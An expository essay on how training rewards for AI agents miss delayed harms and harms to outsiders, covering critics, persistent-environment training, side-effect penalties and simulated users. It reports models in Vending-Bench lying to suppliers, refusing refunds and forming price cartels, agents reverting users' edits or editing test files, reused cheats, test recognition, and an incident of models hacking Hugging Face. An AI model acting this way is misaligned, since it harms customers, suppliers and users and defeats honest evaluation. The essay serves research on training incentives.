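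Besides affecting these scores, the hidden solution lets a designer penalize some mistakes before they cause harm. A designer who knows the correct renewal date for every customer can penalize the faulty billing edit immediately, weeks before an invoice would go missing, which shortens the harm horizon to a single turn. But this works only for mistakes that the hidden solution includes, so it could still miss a colleague's lost work.

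Huo and colleagues use information that is easier to obtain, the environment's own replies. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the reply "Nothing happens" counts against an action, and a reply such as "You pick up" followed by an object counts in its favor. Long runs of unproductive actions also count against the agent. These signals strengthen or weaken the reward each step would otherwise get.

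With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method reached 95.3% success on ALFWorld, compared with 77.9% for ordinary group-relative training and 90.9% for GiGPO, an earlier method that also assigns credit to steps. Its lead over GiGPO was smaller on WebShop, a simulated online shop (75.9% against 73.8%), where another method did better than both.

Immediate replies, like other intermediate scores, are a poor guide to delayed harm. A method that rewards the message "file updated" could reinforce the faulty billing edit more strongly than a final score alone would.

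### Predicting the final score

A *critic* is a second model that reads an unfinished attempt and predicts its final score. If the prediction drops just after an action, the drop counts against that action. A critic can therefore link an early action to a cost that appears much later in the same episode. For example, if attempts in which the agent skips a backup tend to end badly, the critic learns to lower its prediction as soon as the agent skips one, even when nothing has gone wrong yet.

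Yang and colleagues trained their command-line agent with a critic as large as the agent. They rewarded the agent according to how many automatic checks its finished work passed. The agent solved 64.0% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning. Group-relative training with the same reward and hardware budget reached 51.7%. This comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage somewhat, because the group-relative score comes from 10 and 20 updates into training and the 64.0% from 110. Group-relative training also needed several attempts at each task for comparison, whereas with the critic every attempt could be at a different task.

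A critic can't supply information that the scores lack. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues improved the critic's predictions, but the agent's reward stayed flat. They concluded that better prediction cannot reveal progress that the checks never reward, and the same must hold for delayed costs that the checks never penalize. The training signal is also weaker when the checks catch a delayed cost only some of the time. If a mistake should lower the score by 0.3 points but its effects appear before scoring only 4% of the time, an accurate critic will learn to lower its prediction by only 0.012 points.

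Critics are also less accurate when an action's results come much later in the same episode. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, paused attempts partway, tried several next actions from the same point and ran each to the end multiple times. They then checked whether an ordinary critic had ranked the actions in the same order as the real results. The critic was less accurate for decisions further from the end of the attempt, and close to chance for the earliest ones.

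In a long episode, the harm from early actions has the most time to appear, but an ordinary critic's estimates are least accurate for those actions. The last actions are easier to evaluate, but the episode ends too soon after them for much of their harm to appear.

Liu and colleagues improved on this by having the critic also predict the probability that the task will succeed. Each action gets credit according to how that probability changes over the following steps, and training gives this credit less weight when the predictions have been unreliable. Their method beat the strongest alternative by up to 4.1 percentage points. On BFCL-v4, a test of using software functions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.75% with the full method and 43.25% without the success prediction. These gains are in task completion and don't reflect costs that the definition of success leaves out.

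Running different actions from the same saved state, as Liu and colleagues did for their test, is also the most direct way to establish which action caused a harm. A developer could restore the billing system to the moment before the date edit, run it forward with and without the edit, and compare the number of missing invoices. Zhang argues that scores from critics and AI judges are only stand-ins for this comparison unless someone checks them against it. Restoring the agent's text history alone isn't enough, because two systems with identical histories can differ in ways the text doesn't record. The obstacle is that each comparison requires more runs of the environment, and for slow harms each run has to last long enough for the harm to appear.

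### Correcting a single turn

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used another approach for its Composer 2.5 model. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company's own account, gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and goes on to make hundreds of valid tool calls. The one mistake hardly affects the final reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it.

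Cursor's method goes back to the faulty turn and inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities *without* the hint towards those it had with the hint. The model still learns from the rest of the attempt through the overall reward.

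This avoids two of the problems above, because the correction goes to the turn that needs it and doesn't depend on differences between attempts. If all eight billing attempts contained the same date mistake, a hint about renewal dates could correct them all, whereas a group comparison would give each an advantage of zero.

Cursor gives no separate result for the hints, so it is unclear how well they work. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. But the model also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so the score can't show how much the hints contributed.

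The method also needs a person or program to know which turn was wrong and what the agent should have done. That is easy when a tool is missing, because the error message arrives at once. A hint about renewal dates is just as easy to write, but only after someone discovers that the invoices are missing.

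## Do persistent environments make agents bear the costs they leave behind?

The missing invoices don't affect the billing agent's score if its episode ends before anyone looks for them. If the developer skipped the reset and gave the agent another job in the same system, such as reconciling the month's accounts, the agent would run into its own mistake and might score lower on the new job. This is the hope behind *persistent environments*, in which files, memory or other state carry over from one task to the next.

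A persistent environment can teach an agent to be careful only if the problems the agent leaves behind lower a later score, and the training update attributes that lower score to the earlier task. Recent experiments show that problems do carry over, but most training methods do little or nothing to link later scores to earlier tasks.

### Forty tasks without a reset

Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, removed the resets between tasks in two existing benchmarks. One of them, GAIA2, tests personal assistants on a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Each agent worked through up to 20 tasks in one session, and its conversation, files and changes to the apps carried over from one task to the next.

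In SWE-Bench Pro, agents must fix reported problems in real code repositories, and here a session could include up to 40 tasks. The conversation and the agent's home directory carried over between tasks, but the researchers restored the repository to a fixed version before each one, so bad code from one fix never interfered with the next. Some other benchmarks do leave an agent's code in place as the codebase evolves.

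The researchers ordered the GAIA2 tasks so that a correct solution to one never made a later one impossible. They had to drop 65 of the 160 "execution" tasks, which change things in the apps. For comparison, each agent also did every remaining task from a clean start.

In one GAIA2 session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether 130 was enough. Scripts with a fixed stopping point were common. Across 1,574 task runs in which agents automated this kind of fetching, runs with these scripts succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked they had every record. The comparison pools different models and tasks without adjustment, so part of the gap may come from harder tasks.

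Froger and colleagues tested three models, none of them the newest at the time. Average success fell only slightly for Claude Opus 4.6 (1.7 points) and GPT-5.4 (0.3 points), but it fell by 5.9 points for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Reliability fell more widely, with the share of tasks that a model solved in *every* repeated run dropping in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, that share fell by 7.6 points, while average success fell by only 0.2.

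All three models also put in less effort, writing 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task than when they started fresh. Some of this is sensible, since an agent that already knows a codebase has less to look up. DeepSeek v4 Pro made the largest cuts on SWE-Bench Pro, and it edited existing test files 542 times when it did the tasks in sequence, compared with 56 times when it did them separately. In a real project, weakened tests would miss later bugs. Here the researchers restored the repository, which removed the edits, so they could not break anything in the next task.

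Giving the models a fuller record of their past work did not solve the problem. When the researchers enlarged the context window to a million tokens, so that nearly the whole session stayed in context, all three models scored between 4.3 and 15.1 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro than they did from a fresh start.

### Why the update can ignore inherited trouble

The agents were not trained during those tests. Training with plain policy-gradient methods would not necessarily have taught them to leave less trouble behind, even though their actions affect their own later rewards. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that takes 1 point today instead of giving 10 to the next day's agent.

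*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with very simple agents. At every step, an agent either cooperates or defects. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step, so one that always cooperates earns half a point more per step than one that always defects.

A plain policy-gradient learner that credited each action only with the current step's reward learned to defect. State carried over between steps, because each reward also depended on the previous action. But when earlier cooperation raised the reward, the update credited the current action. Defecting scored half a point more than cooperating on the current step, regardless of the previous action.

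The billing agent would be in the same position. If it reconciles the accounts badly because invoices are missing, this kind of update discourages the way it reconciled them, not the faulty date edit, which was part of an earlier task that has already been scored.

Some training set-ups produced cooperation anyway. One was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has been cooperating tends to have a high reward when the learners are compared, so its behavior spreads. Another was Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. Agents mostly repeat their previous action, so the estimate for cooperating came largely from steps that followed cooperation and was too high. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, although the algorithm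 ignored future rewards.

Developers add this sort of selection step when they compare several training recipes and keep the one that does best over long sessions. This might favor tidier agents a little, though Carlsmith cautions that such outer loops can exert much weaker pressure than the training updates.

Krueger and colleagues treated cooperation as a failure. They worried that systems such as news recommenders could improve their accuracy by making users more predictable, and they wanted to keep that incentive hidden from the learners. To do so, they rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that each left its gains to another learner. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the plain learner's level. A developer who wants agents to answer for what they leave behind would need to do the opposite and keep each agent in the same environment.

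### Giving a task credit for what follows

Froger and colleagues built such an arrangement. Their method, Seq-RL, gives each task *downstream credit*, a part of its reward that depends on later tasks in the same session. They used it to train Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on phone-assistant tasks like those in GAIA2:

1. The original model works through a series of tasks until its history passes roughly 100,000 tokens. The researchers save the whole session, including files and the state of the apps.
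2. From that saved point, the model in training attempts the next six tasks without a reset. It does this eight times, which gives eight different continuations.
3. A grader scores each task. The score is mostly pass or fail, with some partial credit for making the right changes in the apps.
4. The reward for each task is 0.85 times its own score plus 0.15 times the average score of the later tasks in that continuation. The sixth task has no successor, so its reward is its own score.
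5. The update compares each reward with an average over the whole group, all eight continuations and all six positions together, and adjusts the model's behaviour in that task accordingly.

The long history is *frozen*, meaning that the model never receives credit or blame for anything in it. Only about a quarter of the tasks in these histories succeeded, so the model often starts with what failed tasks left behind. It therefore gets plenty of practice at handling problems it inherits, but it can learn to avoid causing them only within the six tasks that follow.

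### What a shortcut costs

Suppose the agent can take a shortcut on the first of the six tasks, such as a script that doesn't check for missing contacts, and that this lowers the average score of the later tasks by 0.40. The lower average reduces the first task's reward by 0.15 × 0.40, or 0.06. If the shortcut raises the first task's own score by *g*, it also adds 0.85 × *g* to that reward. The shortcut therefore increases the first task's reward whenever *g* is more than about 0.07.

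A gain of 0.08 on the first task is enough to outweigh a loss of 0.40 on each of five later tasks, or 2 points in total.

Because the formula averages the later scores, damage to only one of them counts for less. If the shortcut lowers a single later task's score by 0.40, the average drops by 0.08 and the first task loses just 0.012. If the fifth task did the same damage to the sixth, it would lose 0.06, because its average contains only one score. For the first task, a point of its own score weighs as much as 28 points on later tasks.

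Passing or failing the first task also changes its reward by more than 0.7, so a penalty of 0.06 is hard to distinguish from noise. Most of the penalty for a bad script falls on the later tasks that rely on it, because each one's reward falls by 0.85 times the drop in its own score. An agent trained this way has a strong reason to check the scripts it inherits but a weak reason to write better ones.

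Comparing rewards with the group average can further obscure the penalty for a shortcut. If all eight continuations take the shortcut, scoring 1 on the first task and 0.6 on the other five, the first task's reward is 0.94. The group average is about 0.66 if all tasks are equally long. Because the first task's reward is well above that average, this update strengthens everything the agent did in the task, including the shortcut. Such effects should roughly cancel over many groups, but they make a weak penalty harder to learn from.

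### What the training changed

Froger and colleagues tested the trained model on SWE-Bench Pro, although its training had included no software tasks. They compared Seq-RL with three other kinds of training on the same 9,600 tasks:

| Training | Success from a fresh start | Success in a long session | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8% | 25.6% | 20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | 21.9 |
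| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | 6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no long history | 47.6% | 36.9% | 10.7 |
| Seq-RL: six tasks after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 |

Ordinary single-task training did not improve performance in long sessions, while Seq-RL closed most of the gap. But single-task training after a long history closed nearly as much of it without any downstream credit, and came within about a point of Seq-RL on both parts of GAIA2. Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from practice working in long, messy sessions. Training on six tasks in a row mainly reduced the agent's output tokens, by 21% to 41% compared with single-task training after a long history.

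The researchers also ran Seq-RL with the downstream credit removed, so that each task earned only its own score:

| Test, in long sessions | With downstream credit | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA2, search tasks | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| GAIA2, execution tasks | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 42.0% | 39.1% |

Downstream credit scored higher all three times, by 1.7 to 2.9 points, but the confidence intervals overlap and Froger and colleagues call this "limited evidence". On every test, the version without it also scored slightly below single-task training after a long history, which is a reason not to read much into differences of this size. A weight of 0.15 may be too low to show a clear effect.

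One encouraging result suggests that the Seq-RL model is more careful. In long SWE-Bench Pro sessions, it spent an average of 2.7 turns per task on testing, compared with about 1.1 for the original model and the single-task model. It also tested more when it started fresh. The researchers did not make this comparison for the other versions, so the extra testing may come from the long histories and have little to do with downstream credit.

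None of these results measures how much trouble an agent leaves for whoever comes next. An agent can do better in long sessions by creating fewer problems or by working around the ones it creates. To separate the two, a researcher could save the sessions that two agents leave behind and have the same third agent continue both.

### Other ways to count later tasks

Weighting later tasks more heavily would change the incentive. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets each task's reward to the plain average of its own score and all later ones. In a sequence of four tasks, the first task's own score counts for only a quarter of its reward. A shortcut that lowers the three later scores by 0.40 each would have to raise the first score by more than 1.2 to increase that reward, which is impossible when scores run from 0 to 1.

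This kind of reward can teach an agent to leave something useful behind. In one game, the agent crosses a frozen lake using four controls whose directions are scrambled in the same way for all four tasks. After each task, the agent writes hints for the next. Training raised success on the first task from 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. But only the hints carry over, so the agent can harm later tasks only by writing bad ones.

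Chen and colleagues warn that the plain average may cause problems as sequences get longer. In a sequence of 100 tasks, the first task's own score would make up only 1% of its reward, and the other 99% would depend largely on things it had no influence over. They suggest discounting later tasks or counting only the next few, but either change would also give less weight to harms that take many tasks to appear.

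*SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for only part of what it leaves behind. The agent solves related tasks and keeps a document of useful skills. Its reward for writing the document includes its scores on later tasks, but its reward for solving a task is only that task's score. This makes sense when only the document carries over between tasks. In a shared billing system, solving a task can also do damage, and the agent's reward for solving it would not reflect that damage.

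Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) use pairs of tasks in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*. The agent earns a bonus of 1 on the first task if it succeeds at both and uses a skill from the first in the second. If the skill makes it fail the second task, it gets no bonus but keeps its full score for the first, so a harmful skill earns the same reward as no skill.

### Keeping future tasks possible

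*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) presents an older proposal that does not use real later tasks. It is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, nobody can put flowers in that vase later.

One method gives the agent a bonus for how well it *could* complete possible future tasks from the state it leaves behind. Each task is to reach a particular goal state. A goal *n* steps away is worth γ^*n*, where γ is slightly below 1, and an unreachable goal is worth nothing. With γ at 0.99, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.90. If the agent breaks a vase, every goal that needs that vase intact becomes unreachable, so its value falls to zero.

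This bonus can reward the agent for interfering with people. Suppose a person is about to eat a plate of sushi. No future task can involve the sushi once it has been eaten, so the agent can raise its bonus by taking the plate away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's result with what would have happened if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent then gets no bonus for preserving options that would have disappeared anyway.

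The starting point of that comparison matters for delayed costs. In one example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Some earlier methods compared each step with doing nothing from the step before. Once the door is open, doing nothing also breaks the vase, so those methods give the agent no reason to close it. Comparing with doing nothing from the start of the task gives the agent a reason to close the door.

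When the program could compute the bonus exactly in small grid worlds, the agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

For the billing agent, the bonus would also cover the last task in a session, for which Seq-RL has no later scores. Destroying the only copy of a colleague's work would lower the bonus sharply, because the work could not be recovered in any later task. The date mistake would barely lower it, because the value of each future goal is calculated for the *best possible* later agent, which could correct the date function in a few steps. But the mistake does harm because nobody knows the function needs correcting.

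Krakovna and colleagues also take the default policy as given and treat every goal state as equally likely. To apply their proposal to a company's billing system, someone would have to make hard choices about what "doing nothing" means and which future jobs matter.

### Costs that stay with someone else

In a persistent environment, a problem the agent leaves behind affects its training only if the problem hinders one of the agent's own later tasks and a grader scores that task. The missing invoices could hinder the agent if a later job involved the accounts, and the colleague's lost work could do so only if the agent happened to need the same files. The security flaw makes no task harder until somebody exploits it, and the supplier's overloaded server matters only if it slows the agent's own requests before the session ends.

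Useful cheats also persisted in a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded because of a faulty set-up. Agents that found a way to cheat early in a session kept using it in later tasks.

Developers sometimes end up with persistent environments without planning to. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on Android phones that run in the cloud. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so after each task the system usually just returns to the home screen, and changes to files or the clipboard can remain. Beechey and colleagues regard this as useful training for real conditions, but in their first experiments they still wipe the phones periodically because the remaining changes could make some tasks trivial.

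Their training adds up rewards within a task, so by Krueger and colleagues' reasoning, an agent has little direct incentive to avoid causing problems for the next task. They deal with this by making cleanup part of the task, which can include a final phase where the agent has to restore the phone to a neutral state, for example by deleting a file it created. The consequences of a mess then fall within the task that produced it, so the training update doesn't need to trace effects across tasks. The drawback is that somebody has to specify what counts as tidy.

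Even a full wipe can't undo everything an agent does, because some effects, as Beechey and colleagues point out, lie outside the device, such as posts on social media. If an agent publishes something false or private, the post stays online after the phone is wiped. This harms the people the post is about, but it doesn't make the agent's next task harder, so the agent's later scores don't fall.

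## Do realistic workloads bring in costs to outsiders?

A developer can make harm to other people count in training by adding stand-ins for them to the environment and scoring how the agent treats them. OpenAI did this for users who edit the same files as its coding agents, and the next model was more careful with users' work.

### A simulated user

A request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead a coding agent to run commands that permanently delete files or overwrite changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt such commands when they encountered edits a user had made during the rollout. When an edit conflicts with the agent's plan, restoring the old version of the file is often the quickest way to continue.

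In an ordinary training environment, only the agent edits the files. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a "user model" that made conflicting edits while the agent worked. To earn the full reward, the agent had to finish its task without reverting those edits.

OpenAI brought the loss of users' edits into training by adding a simulated user to the environment and making the reward depend on whether that user's edits survived. The length of the episode had little to do with it. The edit and its loss both happen within the rollout, and a program can check at once whether the edit survived, whereas a real colleague might take hours to notice the loss. Without the simulated user, even a ten-hour episode would have taught the agent nothing about users' edits.

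OpenAI also built a new test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives scores of 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the shortfall from a perfect score halved. It is unclear how much of this gain came from training with the simulated user, because OpenAI reports no version of the model trained without one. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the release, gives the series as 66%, 76% and 88%, which suggests the score had already risen ten points in the previous generation. The commentary says the remaining 12% is still a reason to worry, and proposes that the model stop and check before using the few commands that cause most of the trouble.

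The improvement did not carry over to a harder, closely related test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long rollout while leaving the user's work intact. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work, down from 0.18 for its predecessor. It had apparently learned to leave conflicting edits alone but not to keep track of which work was its own. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.4 Thinking on this kind of task, again with simulated user work, and the score rose to 0.53. If carefulness transfers this poorly in general, developers may need to simulate each kind of harm separately in training.

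### Simulated clocks

The environment also needs to include the unbilled customers from the billing example, and a month has to pass in it. A *simulated clock* can make that month pass quickly. The program that runs the environment sets the date, so when the agent has nothing left to do, the program can jump to the next day and calculate what happened in between.

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, gives an AI agent $500 and has it manage a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers online, orders by email and moves deliveries from storage to the machine. New emails arrive overnight. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Although Vending-Bench is a test, a developer could build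 a training environment with the same design.

A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, writing them would take 7 to 12 days. The simulated clock removes the waiting but not the agent's own work, so it helps most when a short job has effects that take a long time to appear.

In the earlier coverage model, a day of work covers only 1.6% of harms that take 30 days on average to appear. Running the simulated calendar for another 90 days before scoring raises coverage to 95%, and those 90 days might take minutes to compute.

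The 95% applies only to harms that the simulator can produce. For example, a simulation of ninety days will not include a break-in unless somebody has programmed an attacker. If the designers have written rules that produce a fifth of the total harm, the reward can reflect about 19% of the total (95% of a fifth).

### Customers, suppliers and rivals

Vending-Bench includes outsiders who can lose money, so it can be used to check whether their presence is enough to make agents treat them well. Under its instructions, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how several recent models behaved, partly in the Arena version, where competing agents run machines at the same location.

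| Model | Average final balance | Treatment of others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
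| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda. It told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had asked the current supplier for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price, so the lie cut the cost of each soda by about 26%.

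Refusing refunds was also profitable. The website Claude World quotes end-of-year notes in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, listed refund avoidance as a success that had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year". The same model got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had been buying from competitors.

Competitors also fared badly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In one Vending-Bench case, the model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate.

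*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch article, describes a game that shows which penalties the simulation did include. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the machines charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the lower price. The agents could also report each other to a simulated management, which always replied that it might or might not act, but it never acted.

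A rival could retaliate, but nobody enforced any rules, and customers had little power. Andon Labs' list of things that affect sales includes the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, but not a machine's reputation.

Adding reputation would make the simulation more realistic but only partly solve the problem. The machine earns 65 cents a bottle at that game's prices, so refusing a $5 refund is profitable unless it drives away at least eight later sales. The customer loses $5 either way. Real businesses can also profit at other people's expense, and a faithful simulation will reproduce that. To discourage the refusal, the designers would have to deduct more than $5 from the agent's score whenever it withholds a refund it owes. This is closer to what OpenAI did when it rewarded an agent for preserving users' edits.

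The highest earner in the table never lied, so agents may not need to mistreat anyone to score well. But training could still favor mistreatment, because it compares a model's attempts with other attempts by the same model. If Opus 4.6 ends the year a few hundred dollars richer when it refuses refunds, training it on the final balance would favor refusing them, no matter how much an honest model from another company earns.

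There is weak evidence that honesty can cost money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and had dropped their other deceptive practices, but also earned less. However, at its highest effort setting it summarized its history more than twice as often as Opus 4.7 did, so it may have earned less partly because it forgot more.

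All these results come from a simulation, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that they do not prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. One difficulty is that a model can recognize the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 did so and recalled details from the paper about the test. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it finished 12th.

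The agent's suspicions were reasonable, since warnings about dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds appear in the test's public description. If agents come to see simulated customers as part of a test, even a well-designed penalty might teach them only how to behave in tests. Their simulation scores could not then show whether they would treat real customers equally well.

### The computer and the person using it

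Makers of coding agents have made training considerably more like real use. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model in the same harness its customers use, on a mix of tasks that reflects common requests. Each attempt runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that can hold a complete development setup and a browser. A separate copy of Cursor's servers supports tools such as code search.

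Cursor also tests its models on tasks from its own engineers' real coding sessions. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code instead of 7 to 10. In one task, the agent gets a terse bug report and production logs full of unrelated warnings, and has to work out which log entries matter.

These workloads closely copy the computer and the work, but the person using the computer is much harder to simulate. Real users interrupt, change their minds, accept code they have not read, and find out a month later that it was wrong.

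Besides correctness, Cursor's training rewards some of the other things users want, such as concise code, good engineering practice and clear communication. It also penalizes habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. Cursor's researchers watch for new bad habits and add rewards to counter them when necessary. For example, the model at one point started leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

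A Cursor engineer can see all these faults by looking at the finished rollout. The billing company's customers, however, never use Cursor, and they suffer only after somebody deploys the code. None of the rewards in the report accounts for people in their position.

The technology for including costs to outsiders partly exists. Cursor's system can save the full state of a virtual machine, including its memory, and start new copies from that point. Cursor uses this to recover from failures and inspect finished attempts. A developer could use the same feature to copy a finished billing system, add simulated customers and advance the simulated date.

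Security tests have similar gaps. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI notes that its simulated networks lack the clutter that builds up when people use a network, and have no defenders who might notice an intruder and step in. Both gaps make hacking easier than in reality. The simulations also have no people who would lose work or have to clean up after an attack.

### When simulation is good enough

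For some kinds of work, agents trained in a simulation do just as well in the real world. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, studied research agents, which answer questions by running many web searches. They replaced live search during training with a stored collection of documents and added web pages that an agent would probably look for. They then tested the agents on the live web:

| Training | Accuracy on the live web |
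|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| With live search | 35.4% |
| With simulated search | 38.2% |

The simulation also cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the time each attempt spent waiting for results from 186 seconds to 0.8. Chen and colleagues found no gap between simulated and live training in any of their three domains (general web search, finance and science). Earlier work had found such gaps, and Chen and colleagues also found that a fixed collection such as Wikipedia worked less well than the expanded one.

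This result is about finding correct answers. A search agent mostly reads, so the simulation only has to return pages like those the agent would find on the live web. A simulation that trains an agent to avoid harming people must also reproduce how the agent's actions affect them. The document collection contains nobody whom a search could harm, and even if it did, the score would not count that harm.

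Even searching puts a burden on others, because somebody has to run the servers that answer the queries. A single attempt often needs hundreds of searches. Live search services charge for them and limit how fast they arrive, while the stored collection does neither. Training with a weaker search tool made the agents search more persistently and improved their accuracy on the live web. This helps the person asking the question but probably adds to the load on the servers. The billing agent's stand-in for the tax-rate service hides the same kind of burden.

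### Sealed off or connected

Developers leave outsiders out of training partly to protect them. Cursor's virtual machines reach the internet only through a service that filters their requests, which Cursor says is meant to limit any effect on the outside world. This precaution is sensible given the scale of training. Suppose 512 attempts run at once, as many as in one update of the Qwen runs, and each sends 2,000 requests an hour to the tax-rate supplier. The supplier would receive more than a million requests an hour from training alone.

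But the same filter keeps the trouble caused to the supplier from affecting the reward. An agent can learn in training that frequent requests have no consequences, then be deployed where they do. OpenAI first offered its cloud coding agent without network access. Users wanted to control this themselves, for instance because the agent might need to install missing software, and they can now choose which sites it may reach for each project. A deployed agent may therefore affect people it could not have affected from a sealed container.

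Connecting the training environment to the real world would include outsiders, but any harm to them would be real. Sherman (2026) reports in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that in July 2026 two OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In Andon Labs' recent experiment, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and run them with real money and real customers. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money.

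Andon Labs set rules that protected outsiders. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, refunds had to be easy, and products had to arrive within 24 hours. These are good rules for an experiment on the public, but they also rule out some of the conduct seen in Vending-Bench, such as refusing refunds, so the agents had less opportunity to learn the consequences of such conduct.

The experiment also had to run in real time. It lasted 77 hours, so it couldn't show whether customers were still satisfied months later. Developers can speed up time only for simulated people. For harms that are slow and fall on outsiders, they therefore have to either wait for real people to react or simulate them.

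Rewards based on real customers have their own problems. GPT-6.2 Astra finished first without selling anything, with an average loss of $89 per business. Training on those results would have favored doing very little, which keeps outsiders safe but isn't what anyone wants from a business agent.

An artificial outsider would probably be enough to represent the overloaded supplier. A designer could write a stand-in service that slows down as requests increase, and deduct points for excessive use. This would take much less work than copying the supplier's whole business. It is harder to know that the supplier needs a stand-in. OpenAI could see in its agents' rollouts that they were destroying users' edits, and those users were its own customers. But the evidence of an overloaded server is in the supplier's logs, which the developer never sees.

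## Can live feedback or predicted outcomes stand in for waiting?

A developer that can't wait a month for an invoice run can instead reward the agent based on users' reactions to work it has just done, or on predicted consequences. The reactions come from real people, but most arrive within an hour, before delayed costs appear. Predictions can cover years, but they work best for kinds of harm that people have already seen, and training tends to steer an agent towards harms that the predictions miss.

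### A new model every five hours

Cursor's engineers found the user the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate, so they began to train on real ones. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how one cycle works:

1. Cursor releases the current version of Composer, its coding model, to customers who use the "Auto" setting.
2. Software on the customers' computers records how they respond. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
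3. The training system uses the rewards to compute a change to the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to make sure it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the next cycle begins.

The whole process takes about five hours, so customers can get several new versions in a day. The speed also means that almost all the data comes from the version being trained rather than an older one. But the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of them.

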